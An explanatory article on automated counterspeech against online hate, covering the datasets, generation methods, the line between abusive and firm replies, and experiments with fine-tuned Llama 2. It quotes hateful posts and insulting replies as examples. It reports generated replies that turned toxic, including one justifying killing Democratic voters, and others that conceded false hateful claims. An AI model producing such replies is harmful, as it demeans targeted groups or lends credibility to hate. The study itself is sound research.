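# Automatic counterspeech: when generated replies to abuse escalate conflict or turn abusive

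## What counterspeech is and how it came to be automated

Counterspeech is a direct reply that challenges hateful or abusive content. For example, one user posts "I hate Muslims. They should not exist", and another answers "Muslims are human too. People can choose their own religion." Both lines come from *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019), a collection of hateful posts and replies that much later work uses. Another possible reply in the paper, which begins "You are truly one stupid backwards thinking idiot", also opposes the post but insults the person who wrote it. Language models can now generate any number of replies of either kind.

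The recipient of the reply is the person who wrote the hateful post. The target is the person or group that the post attacks, and bystanders are any other people who read the exchange. A counter-narrative is counterspeech that uses facts or arguments, though many technical papers use the term for any civil reply.

Writers disagree about whether insulting replies count as counterspeech. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) defines counterspeech as non-aggressive and informed, which excludes them. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) includes any direct response that seeks to undermine hate speech, and it lists insults among the forms of counterspeech. The wider definition is more useful for studying failures, because the narrow one excludes abusive replies that people and machines do write.

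Platforms can also respond to hate by removing a post, suspending its author or quietly hiding the post from search results. Removal ends the argument without answering it and best suits illegal content, but much hostile material breaks no law. In *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) point out that many users banned from Twitter moved to Gab, a more permissive network. Fact-checking corrects a claim regardless of who makes it or why, but a post such as "I hate Muslims" contains no claim to check. A private warning from a platform relies on the power to punish, and neither the target of the abuse nor bystanders see it. The distinction between private warnings and counterspeech is not entirely clear-cut, since Obermaier and colleagues also count a private message that disputes hateful content as counterspeech.

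The usual case for replying to abuse instead of removing it is that replying leaves everyone free to speak. The evidence that it works better than removal is weaker. *Counterspeech*, a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project (Buerger, 2024), describes an experiment in which 180 people read a discussion thread and then added a comment. Those who read a thread without its most hateful comments wrote less hostile ones, but leaving the hateful comments in place and adding counterspeech had no significant effect. However, the thread was static, so nobody could argue back, and arguing back is a large part of what counterspeech is for.

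### Three audiences

Most of the counterspeakers the Dangerous Speech Project has interviewed say that getting the recipient to apologise or stop is not their main goal, though it is an obvious measure of success. According to Buerger, they write far more often for bystanders, and some hope to reach the "movable middle", people with moderate views who are still open to persuasion. Others write for the target of the abuse, who may want to know that somebody objects.

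A reply can help one of these audiences and fail another. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers, including one study in which factual correction supported the victims of hate speech and kept them from hating back. In another study, which tested counter-narratives against terrorist rhetoric, correcting false information left participants more ready to regard violence as legitimate. The two studies differ in their participants and materials, so they do not prove that a single reply would have both effects, but they make it unsafe to assume that a result from one audience applies to another. Similarly, a reply that acknowledges the recipient's anger may keep that person talking, but Obermaier and colleagues warn that the target may take it as sympathy for the attacker.

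### The usual strategies

Researchers sort replies by strategy, mostly with variants of a scheme that Susan Benesch and colleagues drew up in 2016 for counterspeech on Twitter. The examples below, shortened and reworded from Chung and colleagues' 2024 review, all answer a post claiming that immigrants are invading the country and stealing its resources.

| Strategy | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Facts | "Migrants pay more into the public purse than they take out. Here is a study." |
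| Pointing out a contradiction | "Stealing resources? Think what the Empire took from its colonies." |
| Warning of consequences | "Posts like this can be illegal. Expect a visit from the police." |
| Empathy | "I know things are hard here, but immigrants didn't cost you your job." |
| Denunciation | "Enough of the racist slurs. This is unacceptable." |
| Question | "All immigrants, or only the ones from poorer countries?" |
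| Humour | "Do mention that to the Spanish on your next beach holiday." |

Replies can also encourage empathy for the people under attack, for example by reminding the recipient that human beings will read the post. Some replies address the target instead of the recipient, and Obermaier and colleagues give the example "Refugees are welcome here". They also group humour with insults, since both punish the recipient for breaking a norm.

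People trained in counterspeech choose different tactics from untrained people. Staff and volunteers of anti-hate organisations wrote the CONAN replies, and facts account for 38% of the strategy labels on the English ones, denunciation for 19% and humour for 8%. Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all of them American, for *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*. Correcting misinformation was again the most common tactic, at 70%, but 36% had tried to shame the author of the post. A model that imitates ordinary users will therefore reproduce tactics that the organisations train their people to avoid.

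### Why people wanted to automate it

The first reason for automating counterspeech was the volume of abuse. In a representative German survey that Obermaier and colleagues cite, 45% of people aged 16 and over had experienced hatred online, and in another study only a quarter of the Germans who saw hate speech had intervened. Good replies also take time to write. The operators who wrote the CONAN replies needed about eight minutes for each, and a pilot session had shown that they were too tired to be effective after three hours, which is enough time for about 22 replies.

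Strain and retaliation were the other reasons. Mun and colleagues also interviewed ten experienced counterspeakers, mostly unpaid, one of whom spent up to two hours looking for posts worth answering. Another said of the hostile responses, "for a while, the push back was getting to me". In the survey, 31% had at some time kept silent because they feared anger or threats, 22% because they did not know what to say and 21% because they lacked time. Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues collected replies through online forms instead of from live accounts so that hate spreaders could not trace and attack the operators.

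Automation saves people the time and effort of writing replies to abuse, and it shields them from retaliation. But the most common reason for staying silent in the survey, which 73% gave, was the belief that a reply would make no difference. Automation doesn't make replies more persuasive, and if most replies are useless or harmful, it only produces more of them.

### How an automatic system works

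In the basic system, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) first reads incoming posts and flags those that look hateful. Many classifiers return a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or hostile. Developers build these classifiers by asking people to rate many comments and then training a model to predict the ratings. The score does not measure how much harm a text does, so a politely worded claim that some group is subhuman can score low. Classifiers also inherit bias. Chung and colleagues' review reports that a widely used one from Google's Jigsaw unit tended to mark African American English as toxic and to let anti-Black language through. When a counterspeech system wrongly flags a post, it publicly rebukes someone who did nothing wrong.

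The next step is deciding whether to answer. Human counterspeakers consider whether the author is a troll or a bot, how many people are reading, and whether a reply would push the post up the platform's rankings. The simplest fully automatic systems skip this step and answer every post the classifier flags.

To generate the reply, current systems use a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which word comes next. Developers have two main ways of turning it into a counterspeech writer. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of the desired kind of text, in this case hateful posts paired with good replies. It changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. Qian and colleagues wrote the goal down as a formula. Let c be a conversation, r a reply that a person wrote for it, and D the whole dataset. Training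 searches for the parameters that maximise

Σ log p(r | c), summed over all pairs (c, r) in D,

where p(r | c) is the probability that the model assigns to that reply after that conversation. The formula rewards likeness to the collected replies. Whether a reply calms anyone down does not enter into it, so a great deal depends on how civil the examples are.

In prompting, the developer describes the task in ordinary language and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which describes the model as an assistant specialised in counterspeech against stereotypes, names the language, and instructs it to write a reply that directly challenges the message. In the simplest version, the model receives only the hateful post with these instructions. Fuller versions add the stereotype that the post conveys, whether the post states it openly,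 and whether it covers all members of the group or most of them. Prompting has spread quickly because anyone who can write a paragraph can set up such a system.

The developer should then have the reply checked. They can run the toxicity classifier again on the reply, train a separate filter, or use an LLM judge (a second language model that grades the first one's output). The system then either publishes the reply or passes it to a person. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, argue that the writing may be fully automatic but a human moderator should make the final decision. In their 2024 review, Chung and colleagues likewise recommend using generators as suggestion tools. The experienced counterspeakers in Mun and colleagues' interviews wanted help finding hate speech and full control over everything after that. Some of the ordinary users in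 the survey preferred a stand-in that would speak for them and take the backlash.

After posting a reply, a human counterspeaker still has to deal with the responses. Obermaier and colleagues treat this as a separate phase, but the basic automatic system has no step for it.

### From expert datasets to prompted models

Automating counterspeech required example replies before better models, and researchers published two collections in 2019. For CONAN, trainers at organisations in Britain, France and Italy wrote short, typical anti-Muslim statements, and at least 111 operators answered them, producing 4,078 pairs in three languages. The first item in the organisations' guidelines was "Don't be abusive". Qian and colleagues instead collected 5,020 real conversations from Reddit and 11,825 from Gab, and paid crowd workers to write replies of at most 140 characters that might curb the hate speech.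 Neither project posted the replies, so the datasets don't record how recipients reacted.

Crowd workers cost less than experts but wrote poorer replies. In *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020) sampled 100 pairs of post and reply from each source and found that 76 of the crowd workers' replies only denounced the post, compared with 10 of the experts'. Replies collected from Twitter were often hostile. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on the expert pairs and used it to generate 2,700 new ones. Two non-expert reviewers both judged a pair suitable without changes in only 10% of cases.

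Even so, the drafts saved time. Experts spent 76 seconds per usable pair when correcting or discarding unfiltered suggestions, compared with 480 seconds when writing from scratch. When reviewers first discarded all but the best tenth, the experts' time fell to 49 seconds, but the reviewers had spent about 700 seconds on each surviving pair, so total human effort rose. The strict filter also favoured stock phrases like "This is not true", because reviewers agreed on those most easily. This made the replies duller, which is a drawback if dull replies don't persuade anyone.

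Fanton and colleagues fed the corrected pairs back into training. Over four rounds, the share of GPT-2's output that reviewers accepted without edits rose from 1.5% to 10.9%, and the project ended with 5,000 English pairs covering several target groups. The unedited replies were again the short, stereotyped ones.

Fluent writing also made errors harder to notice. A fine-tuned GPT-2 wrote that 16,938,000 Muslims lived in the United Kingdom in 2016, when the true figure was a little over three million. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2021) responded to this problem with a system that generates search phrases, looks them up in a store of news and Wikipedia articles, and gives the model the five best-matching sentences along with the post. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech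 Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) went beyond single replies with over 3,000 fictitious dialogues between a hater and an operator.

These systems are now obsolete. Tekiroğlu and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The smallest model in *Deconstructing Stereotypes* has about twenty times as many, and even that is modest by present standards. An acceptance rate of one in ten is therefore not a reliable basis for judging what a current model writes. The datasets and their format of one post and one reply have stayed in use longer than the models.

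Large models that follow written instructions have since made special training optional. To keep replies factual, developers now add retrieved documents or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding outputs that score well. Yet *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) notes that most systems still base their replies mainly on the toxic message and make little use of the surrounding conversation or information about the person they are answering.

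## Abusive tone and how it differs from firm disagreement

A reply has an abusive tone when its wording demeans, insults or threatens a person or a group. Condemning a claim or an act is not abusive, however strong the wording. "That is a disgusting lie" condemns a claim, while "You are disgusting" demeans a person. The definition covers everyone a reply mentions, including bystanders and the people it is meant to defend. It depends only on the words, so nobody has to work out what the writer intended, which is useful when the writer is a language model. A correction also does not become abusive because its recipient takes offence.

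Definitions that require counterspeech to be non-aggressive don't clearly separate abusive tone from firm disagreement. They leave unclear whether it is aggressive to call a post racist or to warn its author about a ban.

### Five replies to one post

Suppose somebody posts, "Immigrants are leeches. They don't pay a penny in tax." The post is mild by the standards of hate speech research, and it combines a false claim with an insult to a group.

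| Reply | Abusive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "That's false. Immigrants with jobs pay income tax, and anyone who shops pays sales tax." | No | It contradicts the claim. |
| "This is racist." | No | It condemns the post. |
| "Posts like this can get your account suspended." | No | It states what the platform's rules allow. |
| "You're an idiot." | Yes | It insults the author. |
| "Typical white trash." | Yes | It demeans the author and a whole group of other people. |

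"This is racist" judges a text, and anyone can check that judgement against the text, but it is the reply most open to dispute because the recipient will probably hear it as an insult. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a dataset of replies sorted by strategy, lists calling hate speech racist or bigoted as one strategy while telling its writers not to be hostile, so its designers evidently saw no contradiction. "You are a racist" is closer to abuse, since it judges a person based on two sentences, though some people would defend it as a plain description of the author's views. A counterspeech system can avoid that dispute by using "this is racist", which makes the same objection without judging the person.

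A warning becomes a threat when the harm it describes would come from the speaker or from violence, rather than from enforcing a rule. For example, "You could be banned for this" is a warning, while "I know where you work" is a threat. Dataset labels can blur the difference. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) sorted comments under hateful YouTube videos by strategy. The distinctive words in comments labeled as warnings under anti-gay videos included both "arrest" and "die".

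The slur "white trash" insults people who never saw the post, and using it repeats the post's mistake of judging people by their group. In a footnote to *Hateful Counterspeech* (2022), the philosopher Maxime Lepoutre points out that the phrase usually refers to poor white people, so it is unclear that it attacks a dominant group. This weakens one possible excuse for the slur, that such words can't hurt white people much because they are a dominant group.

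### Toxicity, incivility, anger and bluntness

Abusive tone overlaps with toxicity, but a toxicity score only estimates rudeness and can miss abuse expressed in calm language. For example, "People from your town rarely manage to follow an argument" demeans a group without using a rude word.

Incivility is a breach of conversational manners, such as swearing or writing in capitals. "This tax claim is bullshit" is uncivil but attacks nobody. *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) includes this case in its three-point fairness scale. A respectful reply with no swearing and no attack on the hater gets 3, a mildly offensive reply without attacks gets 2, and an aggressive reply with swearing and personal attacks gets 1. Expert replies from the CONAN collection averaged 2.95, and replies by Twitter users 2.35.

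The annotators at first disagreed about where these lines lay. In the first round, their agreement was 0.63 for the expert replies and 0.53 for the Twitter ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Damo and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements and revised the instructions, and agreement rose to 0.79 and 0.94. People asked to judge tone without written rules are therefore likely to judge it differently from one another.

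A reply can express anger without being abusive. In *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan (2018) distinguishes anger from disappointment. If I am disappointed that you betrayed me, I wish you hadn't, but if I am angry, I imply that you *shouldn't* have. "I'm furious that anyone would write this" makes that moral complaint without insulting anyone. A reply can also be abusive without expressing anger.

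Denunciation means openly condemning a post as hateful, and bluntness means not softening a reply, as in "False. Look it up." Both make disagreement firmer, and a developer who removes them to prevent abuse will get weaker replies that are no safer.

### Polite replies that concede and rude words that refute

A sixth reply to the tax post might read, "It's understandable that you're upset about immigrants not paying their share, but name-calling doesn't help." Its tone is faultless, but it repeats the false claim as if it were true and criticizes only the name-calling, so a bystander could come away more convinced that immigrants pay nothing. Acknowledging that someone is worried about public money would be harmless, but this reply wrongly treats the worry as well founded.

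The way language models currently write makes this error likely. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) found that a prompted model often opened its replies with "It's understandable that". They also found replies that criticised a single word and misread the post. For instance, when somebody used "retard" as a general insult, the model often explained that a word for a person with a mental disability does not promote understanding. They call such replies awkward or counterproductive.

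A toxicity classifier may make the opposite mistake with a reply such as "You call people 'leeches' so that nobody will ask whether it's true. They pay tax." This reply refutes the claim without abusing anyone, but it may get a high score because it contains the insult and the classifier may not detect that the writer is quoting it to reject it. A system that publishes only low-scoring replies could then publish the concession and block this refutation. The section on testing discusses the weaknesses of these classifiers further.

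Another reason to quote abuse sparingly is that repeating a word like "leeches" keeps the image in front of readers. Fraser's *How to talk back* discusses Lepoutre's view that counterspeech which merely denies an idea can fail by making that idea more prominent. This objection concerns what bystanders remember, which a toxicity score does not measure.

### How often human replies are hostile

People who oppose hate online are often hostile themselves. Mathew and colleagues collected 13,924 comments under YouTube videos that attacked Jews, Black people or LGBT people. Annotators classed 6,898 of the comments as counterspeech and marked 2,741 of those, or 39.7%, as hostile. Hostility was twice as common as the next label, denunciation, with 1,331 comments. Only 864 comments had a kind or polite tone. (A comment could carry several labels.)

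The figure is several years old and does not measure abusive tone exactly. The label covered "abusive, hostile, or obscene comments", so it could include comments that swore about the situation without insulting anyone. The comments also responded to videos, often of a preacher or an interviewee who would probably never read them. Mathew and colleagues left out replies to other comments because those tended to become personal and drift off topic. But most automatic systems would operate in exchanges between users, where hostility could be higher.

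Swearing is a poor guide to abuse. Swear words were more than twice as frequent in the counterspeech as in the other comments, most of which agreed with the video or attacked the target group. A filter that counted swear words would therefore have rated the counterspeech as ruder.

How the targets view hostile support is harder to tell. Mathew and colleagues report that members of the attacked communities often objected to it and asked the commenters to stop. But the annotators also checked whether replies agreed with a sample of comments of each type. Under the anti-Black videos, 48% of the replies to hostile comments agreed with the commenter, the highest share for any strategy, compared with 6% for comments in a positive tone. Some of those who disagreed said that kindness would not change the minds of hateful speakers. The sample was small, with ten comments of each type per community,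 and because anyone can reply on YouTube, the percentages do not measure what Black viewers in particular thought.

### How polite machine replies are

Song and colleagues compared human and machine replies on a much larger scale. They gathered 29,181 human replies to hateful Reddit posts. Reddit users had written 14,973 of these of their own accord, and the other 14,208 came from the crowd workers whom Qian and colleagues had paid for their 2019 dataset. Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, then wrote 54,136 replies to the same kind of posts by four methods:

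- a single prompt;
- a prompt for several replies, from which classifiers chose the most relevant and varied;
- fine-tuning on existing pairs of post and reply;
- reinforcement learning aimed at a desired outcome.

A classifier rated the politeness of every reply from 0 to 7. Human replies averaged 2.14 and machine replies 2.37. With so many replies, the difference is statistically significant, but it is less than a quarter of a point. In both groups, about 25% of replies scored 0 and 35% scored 1. The clearest difference was at a score of 6, which 20% of machine replies received, compared with 12% of human ones. Two research assistants rated 100 replies from each source by hand and also found the machine replies more polite. Reddit users were the least polite, and reinforcement learning produced the most polite replies. The fine-tuned model's replies ranged from very polite to impolite.

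We can't tell from these results how many replies on either side were abusive, because a curt reply can be impolite without insulting anyone. The comparison may also make human replies look more polite than they are. Song and colleagues searched Reddit for counterspeech and kept only replies that three separate classifiers recognised as counterspeech. They had trained those classifiers on existing collections that contain many civil replies written on request, so the classifiers may have missed some insulting ones. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the exact averages matter less than the pattern.

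Reinforcement learning produced the most polite replies of any method, but also the vaguest. The assistants also rated from 1 to 5 how closely each reply addressed its post. Replies by Reddit users most often got a 4 or 5, while those from reinforcement learning had a median of 1.5. Many of the reinforcement learning replies repeated the same appeal to inclusivity, empathy and respect, whatever the post had said.

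The assistants could tell human replies from those produced by prompting or reinforcement learning with an accuracy of about 0.95 (1 is perfect). Their accuracy was only 0.55 for fine-tuned replies, although a classifier still reached 0.86. Human writers used more words expressing negative emotion and hatred, while the machine used more words expressing certainty. Some crowd workers' replies also sounded robotic, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", which fits almost any post.

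### The case for harsh replies

Some people would think it wrong to answer hate politely. They would argue that anger conveys how serious a wrong is, that politeness can make hate look respectable, and that the targets of hate owe their attackers no courtesy. If these claims are true, a harsh reply is permissible and may be better than a civil one.

**Anger conveys seriousness.** Srinivasan compares justified anger to the appreciation of beauty. She argues that someone who knows slavery was wrong but feels nothing about it is missing something, even if they always act correctly. Anger is also a way to publicly mark a wrong and call on others to condemn it. Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger often makes matters worse, but denies that this settles whether someone should be angry. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more" has changed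 the subject from whether the anger is justified to whether it is useful.

Lepoutre's *Rage Inside the Machine*, which is about human speakers despite its title, defends anger by pointing to its effects. In his account, listeners come to share a speaker's anger, which directs their attention to features of a situation they had overlooked. William Lloyd Garrison was already an abolitionist when he heard the first public speech by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, but he said it made the outrage of slavery far clearer to him. Anger can also reveal a wrong that nobody has named yet. Carmita Wood recognized through her indignation that a colleague's advances were wrong before anyone had the term "sexual harassment", and reflecting on that indignation with other women helped produce the term.

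Critics reply that anger damages the cause it serves. Lepoutre reports Martha Nussbaum's argument that anger seeks payback, breeds mistrust and makes its targets defensive. Glen Pettigrove cites research in which angry people noticed hostile signals more readily and responded less to evidence against their view. He adds that Abraham Lincoln opposed slavery without showing anger. Lepoutre answers that calmer speakers can supply what anger leaves out, and that fixating on a grave injustice may be better than continuing to ignore it. *Reframing Affective Injustice* accepts that anger may be permissible and useful but doubts that it can be "apt" in Srinivasan's sense.

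Lepoutre's defence also only partly applies to written replies. Garrison was listening to a man who roared and waved his arms, and much of the evidence Lepoutre cites for the spread of anger concerns voices, facial expressions and posture. A short written comment has none of these.

Even if the premise is true, it supports less than it may seem to. An angry reply can call the tax post a cruel lie about people who work and pay their share without being abusive. Srinivasan's own example is a person who wants a treacherous friend to recognise the wrong but doesn't want revenge. Lepoutre goes further, building his case on speakers who sometimes made threats, including Douglass, who once said that slaveholders deserved to have their throats cut. But the benefits he describes come from drawing attention to an injustice, and calling a stranger an idiot draws it to the stranger instead.

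Politeness towards a hateful claim may make it look respectable. If a reply treats "immigrants are leeches" as an interesting contribution, readers may conclude that decent people can disagree about it. Srinivasan makes a related point about sympathisers who tell victims not to be angry. Their advice suggests that the wrong is "not so bad, just a practical problem to be solved". This concern is plausible, and it counts against the reply that finds the tax post "understandable". But a reply can refuse to respect a claim without using an insult, as "This is racist and false" does. Experiments can test whether tone changes how people respond, and a later section describes one that used a bot called Civilbot.

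**Targets of abuse owe no courtesy.** Srinivasan doubts that any duty of civility rules out justified anger at injustice, and this premise is the easiest to accept. It would be strange to criticise an immigrant for answering sharply after reading that immigrants are leeches. Some legal theorists go further. Mari Matsuda, whom Lepoutre discusses in *Hateful Counterspeech*, held that victims may direct even hateful attacks at members of a dominant group, because differences in power make such attacks hurt much less.

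Lepoutre accepts part of this. A poor and obscure white man who abuses an Arab woman on a train lacks authority in society at large, yet most people think he harms her. His case counts against the usual argument that members of oppressed groups can't do serious harm with their words because they lack authority. Philosophers have explained his power in several ways. He may have standing within a smaller group, as a neo-Nazi has among followers. The other passengers may give him authority by staying silent. Or his words may draw force from a long history of discrimination and from similar abuse the woman has already heard.

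The first two explanations apply equally to a member of an oppressed group who vilifies white people, since that speaker can also have followers or a silent audience. The explanation from history does not apply, because slurs against white people have no comparable past and are heard less often by their targets. Lepoutre therefore concludes that the two kinds of speech are not morally equivalent, but that hateful counterspeech can still cause serious harm, above all by provoking violence. His main example is Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam, who told an organisation of about fifty thousand members that white people were devils and snakes.

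One comment under a post about taxes would usually do much less harm than a sermon to followers. The slur in the fifth reply is still hard to justify. A target who owes the author no courtesy has less reason to be polite, but is not entitled to demean people who wrote nothing.

### When the speaker is a machine

All these arguments concern human speakers. A counterspeech bot has not been called a leech and has no family or neighbours for the post to attack, but that alone does not disqualify it from being harsh. Srinivasan mostly sets aside the anger of uninvolved third parties, but she warns that allowing people to be angry only about wrongs close to them can become a kind of moral parochialism. A human bystander with no connection to immigrants can be rightly angry about the tax post.

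The larger difficulty is that the bot may not be angry at all. For Srinivasan, anger is apt only if the person knows of a real wrong, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. If a language model feels nothing, it has no anger that could meet these conditions. Srinivasan objects when critics treat James Baldwin's anger as mere strategy, because Baldwin was a real victim of what he described, but it would be accurate to call such a model's furious wording mere strategy.

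The premise about anger now rests only on anger's effect on readers. Lepoutre holds that people pick up others' anger without first judging whether it is justified, so generated anger might spread as easily as real anger. This makes it riskier, because classifiers sometimes flag innocent posts, and a bot that sounds enraged would then spread anger about a wrong that nobody committed. Lepoutre accepts some misdirected anger in public debate because it is hard to exclude without silencing justified anger too. That reason doesn't apply to bots, since an operator can tell a bot to be firm and calm without silencing anyone.

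The premise about respectability applies almost unchanged to bots, because it depends on what readers infer from a reply rather than on who wrote it. It may matter even more for bots, because prompted models readily call hateful complaints understandable. The premise requires a bot to reject the hateful claim plainly, which it can do without abuse.

The exemption from courtesy does not extend to a bot, because it belongs to the people under attack. The argument from lack of power is also weaker for a bot. One that a platform runs under its own name has an official standing on that platform that ordinary users lack, so on Lepoutre's account its insults could do more harm than the same words from a target of abuse.

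*Should We Publicly Express Anger?* suggests that fighting injustice takes both anger and trust, and that Malcolm X and Martin Luther King each relied on the other to supply what his own way of speaking lacked. If counterspeech also needs both, people who have been wronged are better placed to express the anger, and a machine can supply patient correction.

The answer changes when a target of abuse uses a model to draft a reply and posts it under their own name. The anger is then their own, they can check that the draft expresses it fairly, and all three premises apply again. Those premises support a furious denunciation of the post, but still not a slur. When a fully automatic bot answers every flagged post, the replies don't express any person's anger, and nobody checks them before they are posted.

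## Why language models write abusive replies

Language models learn to continue text, and on the internet one insult often follows another. Four things could make a counterspeech system more likely to write abuse. Its developers may have fine-tuned it on hostile conversations. It may imitate the post it is answering. Its instructions may tell it to match the style of a community or a user. Or the prompt may ask for a harsh type of reply, such as one that shames the post's author.

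The evidence is strongest for hostile training conversations, because one large experiment varied the training data and the prompt separately. It is more mixed for the other three.

### Thirty-six versions of one model

In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Lorenzo Cima and colleagues tested whether replies become more persuasive when the model is given information about the community, the conversation and the recipient. They built 36 versions of a counterspeech generator from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each version answered the same 128 comments from five Reddit communities that discuss American politics. Perspective, the classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, had scored every comment at least 0.5 for toxicity. Obscenity and insults were more common in these comments than attacks on a group, and 85 of the 128 came from r/politics.

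Some versions had no extra training. The researchers fine-tuned the others on one or more of these collections:

- expert-reviewed counter-narratives from Fanton and colleagues' dataset;
- 2,974 replies that crowd workers wrote for Qian and colleagues' Reddit dataset;
- several thousand ordinary comments and replies from the five political communities, to teach the model how people talk there.

The versions also differed in what their prompts included besides the toxic comment. Some included up to two earlier messages from the conversation, and some included ten of the recipient's past comments or a summary of the recipient's interests and writing style. Every prompt asked the model to act as a Reddit moderator and reply "in a respectful manner".

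The researchers published detailed failure rates for seven versions. They called a reply toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5, and degenerate if it was shorter than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), broke off early, or copied at least eight words in a row from the comment. The last column of the table gives the share of replies with no moderating message, which are those that don't tell the recipient to do anything, appeal to a norm such as respect, or open with a command.

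| Fine-tuned on | Added to the prompt | Toxic | Degenerate | No moderating message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Nothing | Earlier messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing | Earlier messages, past comments | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Crowd workers' replies | Past comments | 5.5% | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Counter-narratives, crowd workers' replies | Past comments | 3.1% | 19.5% | 65.6% |
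| Counter-narratives, Reddit conversations | Nothing | 13.3% | 26.6% | 80.5% |
| Counter-narratives, Reddit conversations | Earlier messages, past comments | 8.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% |

The base model, Llama 2 without the extra training, never crossed the toxicity threshold in these three versions, and its highest score was 0.43. But each version had only 128 replies, so a true rate of about 2% toxic replies could still have produced none by chance.

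The version with the highest share of toxic replies was trained on counter-narratives and Reddit conversations. A classifier rated 17 of its 128 replies (13.3%) as toxic, with scores high enough for them to have qualified as toxic comments for the experiment. People did not rate those 17. The researchers asked thousands of people to rate 140 replies, but they chose typical ones, and none crossed the toxicity threshold. Some of the 17 may therefore be coarse rather than abusive. But at least one toxic reply from the version in the last row was plainly not counterspeech. It gave a reason for killing an unspecified "them", who would otherwise "grow up to be adults who will vote for democrats".

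The 90.6% figure needs careful interpretation because a reply can challenge hate without a moderating message. For example, "Immigrants with jobs pay income tax" contradicts a false claim without giving orders or appealing to a norm. Counter-narratives often do this. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on counter-narratives alone, 82.8% of its replies had no moderating message, and only 0.8% were toxic. Cima and colleagues say that the replies without such a message do not function as counterspeech, which is too strong as a general rule.

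Many of these replies did fail, though. One comment mocked the slogan "red tide" because it brings dead fish to mind, and the model answered, "I think it's more about the color than anything else." Another reply told the author of a toxic comment that it couldn't see how the statement was hateful. Human raters also found replies without a moderating message less suitable as counterspeech. (Automatic measures of quality nevertheless ranked the version in the last row among the best.)

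### Hostile training conversations

The Reddit conversations were much more toxic than the other training data. Perspective gave 19.4% of the Reddit pairs a toxicity score above 0.5, compared with 5.0% of the counter-narrative pairs and 1.5% of the crowd workers' pairs. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate its examples, so a model trained on the Reddit pairs should sometimes write toxic replies too.

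The results fit this explanation. Adding Reddit conversations to the counter-narratives raised the share of toxic replies from 0.8% to 13.3%. Cima and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the replies from all the versions to estimate the effect of each ingredient. They estimated that training on Reddit conversations multiplied the odds of a toxic reply (the chance that a reply is toxic divided by the chance that it isn't) by 4.7. They base this estimate on 6,912 replies, but 36 versions answering 128 comments would give 4,608, and they don't explain the difference.

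Giving the models the recipient's past comments didn't make the versions trained on Reddit conversations more toxic, and may have made them slightly less so. The comments were a possible cause because a model given ten comments from somebody who swears a lot might start swearing too. But 9.9% of these versions' replies were toxic without the comments, compared with 7.6% with them.

The amount of information in the prompt can't explain why the model failed more often after it was trained on counter-narratives and Reddit conversations. A model may lose track of its task when it has to handle a comment, a conversation and a user's history all at once, so the researchers compared two versions that received the same information. The base model included a moderating message in all 128 of its replies. After the training, the model left the message out of 116.

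The model's replies lost their moderating message mostly because it was trained on counter-narratives, which argue with a claim and rarely address the person who made it. This training multiplied the odds of losing the message by 7.3, and adding Reddit conversations multiplied them by a further 2.1. The added toxicity came from the Reddit conversations.

This experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of the toxic fifth of the Reddit data. The replies in the other four fifths weren't written to oppose hate either, and many probably agreed with the comment or joked along with it, so training on them could also teach a model to join in. Separating the two effects would have required removing the toxic pairs, retraining the model and comparing the results. The researchers also never trained a model on Reddit conversations without adding counter-narratives, so the effect of the conversations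 alone is unknown.

The crowd workers' replies were the cleanest training data, yet fine-tuning on them alone raised the average toxicity score from 0.050 to 0.142. Mixing them with counter-narratives raised it to 0.285, compared with 0.176 for counter-narratives mixed with Reddit conversations. As the table shows, two versions that weren't trained on the political conversations still wrote toxic replies 5.5% and 3.1% of the time. Cima and colleagues conclude that training on Reddit conversations alone drives toxicity, but these figures suggest that other training data, even clean data, can raise it too.

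Older results also suggest that learning from Reddit doesn't always make a model hostile. Microsoft's DialoGPT learned from 147 million Reddit dialogues, while GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested both models on hateful posts without training them to write counterspeech. On the anti-Muslim posts from CONAN, the largest DialoGPT had an average toxicity score of 0.37 and the largest GPT-2 scored 0.21. On real Reddit posts, DialoGPT scored 0.07 and GPT-2 scored 0.16. The models differ in more than their training data, but if Reddit dialogue reliably produced hostility, DialoGPT should have been more toxic on both sets of posts.

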